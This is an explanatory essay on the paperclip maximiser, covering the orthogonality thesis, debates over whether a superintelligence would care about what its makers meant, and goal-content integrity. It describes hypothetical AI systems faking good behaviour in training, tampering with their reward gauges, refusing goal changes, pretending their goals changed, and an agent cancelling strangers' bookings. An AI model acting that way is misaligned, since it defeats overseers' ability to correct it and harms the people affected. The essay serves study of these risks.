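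The closest human case seems to be the psychopath, who may recognise distress well and not be moved by it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the comparison on his blog in May 2012, when a reader asked whether an AI without empathy would become a psychopath. He wrote that the word suggests a departure from human norms, which never applied to the paperclip maximiser, and he thought it no more apt than calling a nuclear weapon a psychopath. The maximiser would also behave differently, since clinicians associate psychopathy with impulsiveness and boredom, whereas a maximiser would wait ten thousand years if that produced more paperclips.

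The mathematician Timothy Gowers objected in the comments that a highly intelligent being would ask itself why it cared so much about paperclips. To make the machine more believable, Aaronson suggested imagining that each paperclip gave it the robot equivalent of an orgasm. Gowers replied that this made the machine rather human, and that the same might be true of any scenario Aaronson could offer, since whatever people can imagine isn't completely alien to them. Aaronson agreed and said that novelists who write about alien minds have the same difficulty.

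Yudkowsky prefers the comparison with natural selection, which leaves a fatally wounded animal in pain because relieving the pain would not produce more offspring. Natural selection has no sympathy, but it has no understanding either, so it can't illustrate understanding without sympathy, the combination that people find hard to believe. Con artists and psychopaths show that one mind can combine accurate prediction with indifference, at least towards some people, but not that this remains possible at every level of skill.

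### A machine that would know nobody wanted this

The best-known objection is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would surely be clever enough to see that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips.

In 2006, Bill Hibbard objected to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a machine trained to recognise human happiness might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He argued that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

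In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore developed the objection into an argument about logic. The nanny is an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked with pleasure. Loosemore assumes that the nanny knows it can make mistakes, not that it shares human morals. Its concepts fit the world only loosely, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its reasoning short when it runs out of time.

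The engineers then tell the nanny that its plan conflicts violently with what they intended, and that its reasoning is liable to exactly this kind of error. Loosemore argues that the doomsday story works only if the nanny answers "I don't care". He calls the assumption behind this answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, meaning that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt its reasoning. A machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would contain a contradiction. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many considerations could influence each decision.

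The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used a shorter version in a public debate on AI risk in 2023. Seth Herd discusses her argument in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*. She was criticising the story of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. She considered it a fallacy to imagine that a machine smarter than humans in all respects wouldn't understand why people had made the request.

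### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a September 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers meant better than they did. But this understanding is a belief, and the machine would act on it as an end in itself only if its goal referred to what the programmers meant.

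In the maximiser's formula, what the programmers meant is part of K, the machine's knowledge. It counts towards utility only if U, the utility function, includes it. Suppose engineers tell a machine to make paperclips and it is comparing two plans. Running the factory would make 1 million paperclips, and the engineers would certainly accept it. Melting down the town's cars would make 100 million, and the machine estimates a 10 per cent chance that the engineers would accept that.

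A literal machine, whose utility is the number of paperclips, melts the cars. It would do so even if it knew the engineers would be horrified, provided they couldn't stop it. It therefore wouldn't give up any paperclips to find out what they thought.

Another machine gets the same utility from paperclips if the engineers, as they are now, would accept the plan, and none otherwise. Without asking, it expects 10 million paperclips from the cars, so it would melt them too. If it asked first, it could melt the cars when the answer was yes and run the factory when the answer was no. It would then expect 0.1 × 100 million + 0.9 × 1 million = 10.9 million paperclips, 900,000 more than without asking. This machine therefore has a strong reason to ask, although it has the same intelligence and beliefs as the literal one.

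Loosemore's appeal to fallibility doesn't close this gap. A reply on LessWrong, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explains that the machine need not be certain of anything. It would listen to the engineers' protests, update its beliefs and learn that they regarded its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had built it to do what they wanted. Their protests are good evidence that the machine has the wrong goal by their standards, but not that melting cars is a bad way to make paperclips.

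The objection has more force against the nanny than against the maximiser, because people's protests are evidence about happiness. If the nanny's goal is happiness as people understand it, a world full of people begging to come off the drip should make it doubt its plan. But if its goal is a detector's score for brain scans or smiling faces, "happiness" is only the engineers' name for that score.

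Loosemore also proposes "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called such checks an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. The answer depends on how the check works. If the machine merely scores points for hearing "yes", it has a reason to produce a "yes" by any means. If it must do nothing until it has an honest answer, it cannot rewire anyone first. The designers would then have to specify what counts as doing something, since the machine might get the answer it wanted by how it worded the question.

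Bensinger stresses that the programmers must give the first version of the machine its goal before it is clever enough to help them. They could tell it to adopt better values once it understood them, but they would have to define "better", and they might get the definition wrong. By the time the machine could explain the error, it would have no reason to correct it.

Loosemore was more convincing about how people would build intelligent machines. He said the doomsday stories assume a design that reasons by explicit logic towards an explicitly written goal, and he noted that nobody had made such a system work at a human level. He expected more from networks in which many weak constraints act together, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. His example of the safer design was the human brain, but con artists have human brains and use their understanding of what people value to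 cheat them.

### When the goal comes in words

Part of the objection still holds if people can give a machine its goal in ordinary language. "Make paperclips" would then mean what a sensible employee takes it to mean, including the unstated requirement to leave cars and shrines alone. Such a machine would serve people better as its understanding of them improved.

Herd thinks that developers can direct a machine's motives at something it already understands, because modern networks learn gradually. Developers can pause the training when a system understands a good deal about people but isn't yet dangerous, and set its motives then. They might write the goals of an AI agent as plain sentences for the language model inside it to interpret. In a plan by the researcher Steven Byrnes, they would get the machine to think about human flourishing, record which of its units were active, and connect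 those units to the part of the system that assigns value. Earlier theorists ruled out such methods because they feared that a machine whose goals hadn't yet been set might suddenly learn enough to escape. Herd accepts that understanding alone doesn't make a machine want anything, and that goals set in this way might not survive further learning.

An instruction becomes a machine's goal only if the machine has a settled disposition to do what the instruction means. If training has produced that disposition, Mitchell's point is good and the story of the literal-minded factory machine is much less convincing. If training has produced a different disposition, the machine will know exactly what the instruction means and use that knowledge to pursue some other goal.

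Recent failures don't always reveal whether a machine didn't understand what people value or understood and didn't act on it. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026) describes an agent that got its user into a full gym class by finding out how to cancel other people's bookings. The paper proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Schneier and Raghavan think machines have not yet learned to grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. But the gym agent may have known that its user would object. One could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether a reasonable customer would want strangers' bookings cancelled. If it answered no, the agent had the knowledge and didn't use it.

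The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions. This difficulty would remain even if the machine were willing and perceptive. An engineer can say whether he minds about the cars, but he may have no preference between two futures he can barely picture.

### What language models changed

Language models turned this question into a dispute about evidence. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now consider AI easier to align with human values than they once did. He pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. His claim was about producing an explicit function that people can use to judge how good or bad any outcome is, a task between understanding human values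 and caring about them. He didn't accuse the three of having predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values, or claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

A machine that understands human values might still not help developers specify them, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4, however, answered questions about values when asked. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a rough "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. They would still have to make a powerful AI care about that function.

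His evidence that MIRI had expected this task to be hard included a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a much older essay by Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, a man in a wheelchair uses a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building. The device can't understand English, so he specifies only that she should be as far as possible from the building's centre. The building explodes and flings her body into the air. Each revised wish still leaves something out, because the man also cares about her health, her state of mind and, to some extent, the family dog.

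Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Because people's wishes are complicated, what developers have to get into an AI's preferences is complicated too. Getting it into the AI's predictions is much easier. In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky pointed out that the device in the story isn't an AI.

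Bensinger explained that the two jobs differ because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has bad values. A machine that is wrong about the melting point of steel will make bad paperclips, while a machine with bad values can be right about steel and everything else. One reader objected that developers decide what training punishes, so they can punish bad conduct too. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi and believes that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get the chance. It would behave just as well in training as an AI with the intended goal.

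Another critic remarked that dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good also takes very little code, and nobody thinks this solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the AI, with access to its whole plan, and generate comments on every step.

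A built-in judge of this kind would be useful, but a powerful search would also find its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. Someone who shows it a hundred harmful plans will probably never see this mistake. A maximiser that submits a billion will have about a thousand wrongly approved plans to choose from, and it will pick the one that produces the most paperclips. Judgement as good as an ordinary person's may therefore be good enough for an assistant but far too unreliable for a superintelligence.

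Barnett has a reasonable case about the history. MIRI's talks and essays did present wording the goal as a serious difficulty, alongside making a machine care about it, and language models have made an approximate wording much easier to obtain. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who conceded that neither the colleague nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. But this progress doesn't solve what Yudkowsky and Bensinger regard as the main problem.

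In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for its title. They argue that the misbehaviour it cites as a sign of alien drives looks more like human failings, and that developers have made each generation of models safer by correcting the faults of the one before. Defenders of the book reply that such corrections work only while people can still make them, and that people will get no second try with the first machine able to overpower its makers. In its position statement *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), MIRI still considers a superintelligence "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI won't come to care about people merely because its training text contained the idea, though whether such training instils values in other ways is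 a separate dispute.

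## Why would greater intelligence not bring better goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from the axes of a graph, which stand at right angles to each other. If one axis shows how intelligent an agent is and the other shows its final goal, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. Most children grow less cruel as they learn what other creatures feel, but on this view a machine that understood far more than any adult would not have to outgrow its goal of making paperclips.

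Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever those ends are. Some philosophers think that a mind with absurd ends can't be fully rational. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

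The narrow definition suits a question about what a machine would do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky remarks that if something can build a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star), it hardly matters whether people call it intelligent. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon reply that the argument for AI risk also relies on a broader kind of intelligence. Whether that broader intelligence would change a machine's goals depends largely on whether there are moral truths for it to find.

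The philosopher Stuart Armstrong begins his defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) with examples of scientists. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, the Japanese army's head of germ warfare, experimented on prisoners. Such cases count against the idea that intelligence reliably improves people, but they are weak evidence about minds far beyond the human range. These scientists all had human brains and upbringings, so they occupy only a small part of Bostrom's graph.

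### Goals that do not fit

Bostrom says "more or less" because he allows exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a very complicated goal. A thermostat can't have the goal of a just and lively civilisation, because it has nowhere to store a description of one, and a stored description would be its goal only if it affected what the thermostat did. Another exception is a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which probably won't stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

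Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". His counterexamples include a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or that the agent would need twenty years to consult each time. Another uses a Gödel statement, a true sentence that a given reasoning system cannot prove. An agent that wanted to prove the Gödel statement of the cleverer agent it could become would defeat its purpose by becoming cleverer. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

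Some goals are impossible to achieve. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent could presumably have this goal, but no amount of intelligence would help it succeed.

None of these exceptions rules out the paperclip maximiser. Its goal can be stated in one line, is easy to pursue and has nothing to do with its intelligence. Human welfare is a harder case, because nobody knows how long a full description of it would be. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that makes paperclips or counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

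### Hume on belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If you believe it will rain, you will fetch an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. Hume even held that someone who would let the whole world perish to spare one finger a scratch need not be reasoning badly. If he was right, a machine could learn every truth about goodness and still make paperclips, because none of its new beliefs would give it a new final goal. People who expect intelligence to bring goodness usually assume that an intelligent agent will find out what is good and that this knowledge will make it want to do good, and Hume's view contradicts the second assumption.

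Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, and Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on it. He suggests that even if beliefs about goodness can motivate an agent, a stronger desire might outweigh them. Or an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Finally, a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still steer the world towards a goal.

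The appeal to a stronger desire concedes the most. If the belief that it is wrong to destroy a town's shrine motivated the machine even slightly, it would spare the bell when destroying it would yield only a handful of paperclips, as the agent that cared about the shrine would. In a pure maximiser, the desire for paperclips must always outweigh any other motive.

The suggestion that the machine might never acquire the beliefs is hard to reconcile with its being superintelligent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a machine could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. To keep the suggestion, he would have to say that the machine could do all this thinking without forming the kind of belief that motivates. The alien machine avoids this problem, but the case is hard to assess because so little is known about such machines,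 and natural selection, which steers towards results without beliefs or desires, isn't intelligent.

Even if Hume was right, his view only removes an objection to the thesis. Its defenders still need separate arguments to show that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

### How many minds there could be

The quickest of these arguments rests on the number of possible minds. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) describes the range of possible minds as large enough to include agents with almost any preferences, including powerful paperclip maximisers. People underestimate this range because they know only human minds. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, yet anyone who saw their brains side by side would recognise how similar they were. Arbital argues that if it takes a million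 bits to write down the design of a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and a claim that no mind has a certain property is false if even one of them has it.

But the number of possible minds could be used to argue for minds with almost any property, including brilliant ones that believe two plus two makes five. A reader commenting on the Arbital page mentions minds with circular preferences, which like apples better than pears, pears better than plums and plums better than apples. Anyone could take such a mind's money by getting it to pay, again and again, to swap its fruit for one it likes better. The reader also points out that there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet none has two different prime factorisations. The page grants that a sceptic could reasonably take the number of possible minds to support only the weakest version of the thesis. The thesis needs a more specific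 argument for why liking paperclips doesn't damage a mind as a false belief about arithmetic would.

### Building the machine out of questions of fact

Yudkowsky explains this by using his definition of the maximiser to describe how one could be built. A machine could be good at predicting how many paperclips each action would lead to without having the goal of making any. Connecting its predictions to its motors, so that it always takes the action with the highest number, would make it a paperclip maximiser, and more accurate predictions would make it more capable.

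According to Arbital, when the maximiser takes a person apart for raw material, it has concluded only that doing so leads to more paperclips, which may well be true. It isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. This also makes its preference different from bad arithmetic. A machine that believed two plus two makes five would order the wrong amount of wire, but preferring paperclips to people doesn't require any such mistake.

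A critic might answer that questions of fact can't be separated so neatly from goals, because a machine with limited time must choose which experiments to run and which problems to think about, and that choice needs some standard of importance. The Arbital page acknowledges this gap and uses instrumental convergence to address it. The machine can rank its research by how much each result would help it make paperclips. Since making paperclips requires metallurgy, energy and computers, it will end up studying most of what a curious scientist would study. If a person could see that a little idle curiosity would lead to more paperclips in the long run, a machine at least as clever could see this too, and would set aside time for it.

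Armstrong's version of the recipe uses two machines. One is an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and does so accurately. The other is an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. It asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together the two machines act as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks that no such maximiser could exist must also think that nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be odd if this skill worked only for certain goals.

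The argument is good, but it depends on an obedient Oracle. An Oracle that had come to care about people might give false answers to a machine planning to melt down their cars. To rule this out, Armstrong has to assume that a system can be superintelligent at prediction without having final goals that interfere with its answers. Someone who believes that great intelligence always brings concern for others would reject that assumption too.

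### Paid by the paperclip

Arbital also uses a human example to argue that the task of making paperclips doesn't itself make a planner stupid. If rich aliens credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special difficulty in planning for paperclips. They would study steel and build factories, and they wouldn't forget to eat.

People's final goals may be fairly similar, but they can apply their intelligence to almost any task, including tasks they do only for wages or under threat. Armstrong notes that someone with a gun to their head will put great effort into whatever the gunman wants, and is no less intelligent for it. Employees have written long, emotional press releases that they didn't agree with, and others have organised the logistics of genocide.

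Someone the aliens paid to make paperclips would be doing it for the money, a motive the maximiser lacks, and would probably stop when the payments did. The example therefore shows that a mind can plan brilliantly for paperclips, but not that it can want them for their own sake. Arbital acknowledges this difference and gives a condition under which its argument would be wrong. If a machine could keep wanting paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they were, this blind spot might limit its intelligence, and a superintelligence that worked for pay would outdo it.

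Armstrong tries to close the gap by building the gunman's threat into the machine. One part of the program counts paperclips and punishes the rest of the program if there are too few. The rest is a capable planner whose only goal is to avoid punishment. The counting part needs little intelligence, but the machine as a whole now makes paperclips without an outsider rewarding it.

Armstrong's machine would work well as long as its planner couldn't reach the gauge. Once it could, the easiest way to avoid punishment would be to make the gauge show a high number, whatever had happened to the paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss machines that tamper with their own gauges in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They conclude that people would have been mistaken about such a machine's final goal, which was always a high reading.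 Armstrong's machine might therefore fail as a paperclip maximiser, but a high gauge reading is no better a goal than making paperclips.

### Swapping the utility function

The maximiser's utility function, U, counts paperclip-seconds. If we replaced U with a function that counts the years children spend in good health, and left the machine's knowledge, probabilities and search for the best action unchanged, it would work for children's health with the same intelligence. Anyone who thinks that machine is possible seems to have no grounds for denying that the paperclip maximiser is possible too.

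Armstrong accepts that the thesis is trivially true for machines built on this plan, but he points out that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings don't have a separate slot for a utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that classical decision theory assumes this separation in advance. Knowledge and goals do get mixed up in practice. If a programmer wants a strong chess program to lose instead of win, the program can keep the rules and the search, but it would have to relearn how to judge positions, because it learned that by trying to win. This makes the swap harder but not impossible.

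Even a small loss of efficiency could matter to a machine that had rivals. In comments on the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expressed surprise that other readers were 99 per cent sure of the thesis. He took it to mean that machines could be about equally efficient whatever their goals, and he could think of several ways for that to be false. Machines whose only goal was to spread their own influence might have an advantage over machines that had to keep all their parts working towards something else. Perhaps developers can reliably train a machine whose goals concern only its own inputs, such as a reward signal. A complicated goal might also take more work to apply at every level of a large system.

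Christiano illustrates the effect of a small loss of efficiency with two projects that race to take over the world. If luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two, a project that is 5 per cent less efficient than its rival still has about a 48 per cent chance of winning. He calls such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He also thinks that if the orthogonality thesis fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. So people who hope the thesis is false because that would rule out the paperclip maximiser may be mistaken.

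### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

Armstrong then argues that if no highly intelligent machine could have a certain goal, no process of training or evolution could produce one that did. A human society that spent a million years trying to design one, with vast resources and every reason to succeed, would have to fail. The society couldn't even pursue the goal effectively itself, because a well-organised society is also a system that works towards goals. This last claim is very hard to believe for paperclips, since a rich country determined to make them would make a great many.

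He also imagines an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which theorists can describe mathematically but nobody could ever run. Suppose its goal is paperclips and it has to design a machine that could really exist. If it would succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the designer isn't. But the thought experiment establishes only that the ideal agent would find the best possible design, not how good that design would be, which is what Christiano questions.

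Armstrong is most persuasive against the idea that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. He quotes a question from an online discussion: how good at chess would a chess computer have to be before it started feeding the hungry? The builders of a machine usually want it to keep the goal they gave it. If they suspected that its goal would change as it grew cleverer, they would do everything they could to prevent this, and so would the machine if it was improving itself. Convergence would require all these efforts to fail every time. Armstrong grants the much weaker claim that some goals might be impossible for a superintelligence to have. But if designers do keep failing to produce the goal they intend, he sees no reason to expect the results to be a few good goals rather than a wide variety.

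### Why the machine would keep its goal

Goal-content integrity is an agent's instrumental reason to keep its final goals as they are. Bostrom explained it in 2003 with the example of friendship. Someone who tries to make himself want to hurt you isn't your friend, because a true friend also wants to go on caring about you.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, takes the maximiser through the same reasoning. Something has made it wonder whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. It needs a standard for "better", and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. Write U for its present utility function and V for the new one:

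switch to V only if E[U | switch to V] > E[U | keep U]

E is the expected value. U appears on both sides because the machine scores both futures in paperclips. V affects only its prediction of what it would do after the switch. Suppose it expects to make 100 million paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 2 million, for the paperwork of running nature reserves, if it switches. It will keep its goal, even if it agrees that the reserves would be much better for the herons.

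The same reasoning applies to good goals. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to be murdered and knows that he would kill people after taking it. Bostrom thought that, for the same reason, a superintelligence whose top goal was friendliness would not deliberately get rid of that goal.

This stability depends on how the machine is built, not on intelligence alone. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that self-modification is harmless only if an agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. A machine that judged them by its future utility function could adopt one that gave every outcome the maximum score,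 and it would rate that change highly. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction when he says that the maximiser maximises expected paperclips, not expected utility, meaning that it does not seek a high score for its own sake.

The argument also assumes that the agent has a definite goal. Bostrom grants that human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal, so the reasoning may not apply to them. People often let their values change, sometimes on purpose. A person who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. An AI with motives as mixed as a person's might change in similar ways, and goal-content integrity would give no way to predict the direction.

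The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is the point in dispute. The reply clarifies the definition of a paperclip maximiser but doesn't show that anyone could build a machine that stayed one.

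### When it would change its goal

Even a perfect maximiser would give up its goal if that led to more paperclips. Bostrom lists several reasons an agent might change its goals. It might want to make its promises believable, or to satisfy or frustrate others who care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete part of a long utility function to save storage, if that part was very unlikely to affect its decisions.

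Häggström imagines a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. It captures the maximiser, reads its code and gives it an ultimatum. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will make a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, and look after it for good. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

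The maximiser would accept the captor's heap of paperclips only if it were very sure that it couldn't escape. If it hoped to turn the observable universe into 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips, it would refuse the heap if it saw even a one in 10³⁸ chance of escaping and carrying out its plan. The captor could fix this by offering more paperclips. Häggström adds that the outcome depends on the machine's theory of rational choice. It gives in under the two classical theories, but it might refuse under functional decision theory, which is newer and disputed, because agents known never to yield to blackmail give nobody a reason to blackmail them.

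Miller and colleagues identify three conditions for such changes to make sense: the machine must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. In a story that opens their paper, a young paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off and wouldn't believe a promise to be kind. It rewrites itself to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can check. As a result, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

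They also describe how a maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and each one would still count towards its original goal of making more paperclips.

Miller and colleagues use these cases to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak version holds only that each combination is possible in some environment. They reject the strong version. A machine much more powerful than all others can keep whatever goal it has, but one with a few powerful neighbours will probably adjust its goal to win their trust. Where many equal machines compete for the means of survival, each may have to trade away almost all of its original goal, and the survivors could end up with nearly the same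 one.

This does link intelligence to goals, since a more intelligent machine will notice more occasions when changing its goals would benefit it. But the link offers people little comfort, because the machine would move towards whatever goals the powerful agents around it reward, which could be kindness, revenge or making thumbtacks. People can benefit only while the machine needs their goodwill and they can read its goals. At present they can't reliably read the goals of a large neural network, so a machine like the one in the story might find it easier to pretend that its goals had changed.

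### Possible, buildable, likely, default

The orthogonality thesis is easy to confuse with stronger claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to the name, because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". They then read the thesis as a claim about the AI systems people will actually build, which, according to the essay, makes safe AI sound extremely unlikely. Even a complete lack of correlation wouldn't imply that, because all the systems might have good goals, with the more intelligent ones having no better goals than the rest.

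The most modest claim is that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. The swapped utility function and the recipe made of questions of fact both support this claim well, and anyone who denies it has to accept Armstrong's list of unlikely consequences. Christiano raises the main remaining doubt, which is whether such a machine would be fully as efficient as its rivals.

Whether people could build a paperclip maximiser is a separate question. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent. Armstrong says that his arguments make the practical claim more probable but don't prove it. A given method may also work for only some goals. The Arbital page mentions a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory data, and nobody could easily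 adapt it to want diamonds or paperclips in the outside world.

None of these arguments shows that such a machine is likely. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, compares it with a species that strives for its own extinction, which is possible but would rarely if ever be produced by natural selection. The existence of 2^1,000,000 possible minds isn't evidence that it is likely, because developers don't pick designs at random. They choose data, reward some kinds of behaviour and discard the systems they dislike. Marks also argues that training could still produce dangerous goals, but this claim needs evidence about training, which the thesis doesn't provide.

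The strongest claim is that a superintelligence would have a goal people would find worthless unless its developers found some special way to prevent it. MIRI argues for this on grounds other than the orthogonality thesis, such as the fact that many different internal goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also treats the thesis as only one premise in the case for catastrophe. That premise is that a machine's skill at reasoning from means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that developers who want a machine to have good goals must design it to have them. If they get the goals wrong, they can't count on the machine to correct the mistake as it becomes more intelligent.

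## Would a superintelligent machine see that its goal is trivial?

A goal is trivial if reaching it would be worth very little, so the answer depends on whose standard of worth the machine applies. A paperclip maximiser would know that people find a universe of paperclips pointless, but no goal could matter more by its own standard, which counts only paperclips. Philosophers disagree about whether some goals are worthless by a standard that holds for every mind, and whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that standard and act on it.

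### Worthless to whom?

Someone with a very broad view of value might think alien music, friendship between machines and humour that no human could understand are all worth having, and still see no value in a galaxy full of paperclips that nobody uses or looks at. But if it is good, other things being equal, for any mind to get what it wants, the paperclips have a little value as long as the maximiser exists and wants them.

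Other people think that worth is always relative to an agent. On this view, "trivial" is like "nearby", whose meaning depends on where the speaker is standing. Neither the townspeople, to whom paperclips are trivial, nor the maximiser, to which the town's shrine is trivial, is mistaken. People who hold this view can defend the shrine as fiercely as anyone else, but they don't expect to persuade the machine by proving it wrong.

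The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, asks how people should treat beings whose values seem pointless to them ("Clippy" is a nickname for the maximiser). He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips, which they store in boxes in their back gardens. Carlsmith thinks a liberal society should treat this as their own business, like stamp collecting or noise music. He would also mostly leave alone a peaceful alien civilisation that spent everything on paperclips, provided that nobody in it suffered. He would not extend the same tolerance to sadists with a torture chamber in the garden, because their values are evil and not merely meaningless.

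Later in the story, the paperclip lovers become so productive that they acquire most of the resources of the future without cheating or threatening anyone. Everybody else keeps a large and secure plot, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from a machine killing everyone. He compares this outcome to one country beating another in a race to settle empty land.

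In the usual story, the maximiser kills people and then wastes what it took from them. But the killing has little to do with how trivial the goal is. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible would also have a reason to break up human bodies, because the same atoms could produce more pleasure in some other form. Both agents lack what he calls "niceness", which includes giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He argues from his own values and does not claim that intelligent agents in general would come to share them.

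### An argument with two kinds of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have a more demanding view of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they reduce the usual case for catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People who accept both conclude that superintelligent AI could end humanity.

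Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a much higher level. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Because the word changes meaning, the two premises together don't prove the argument's conclusion.

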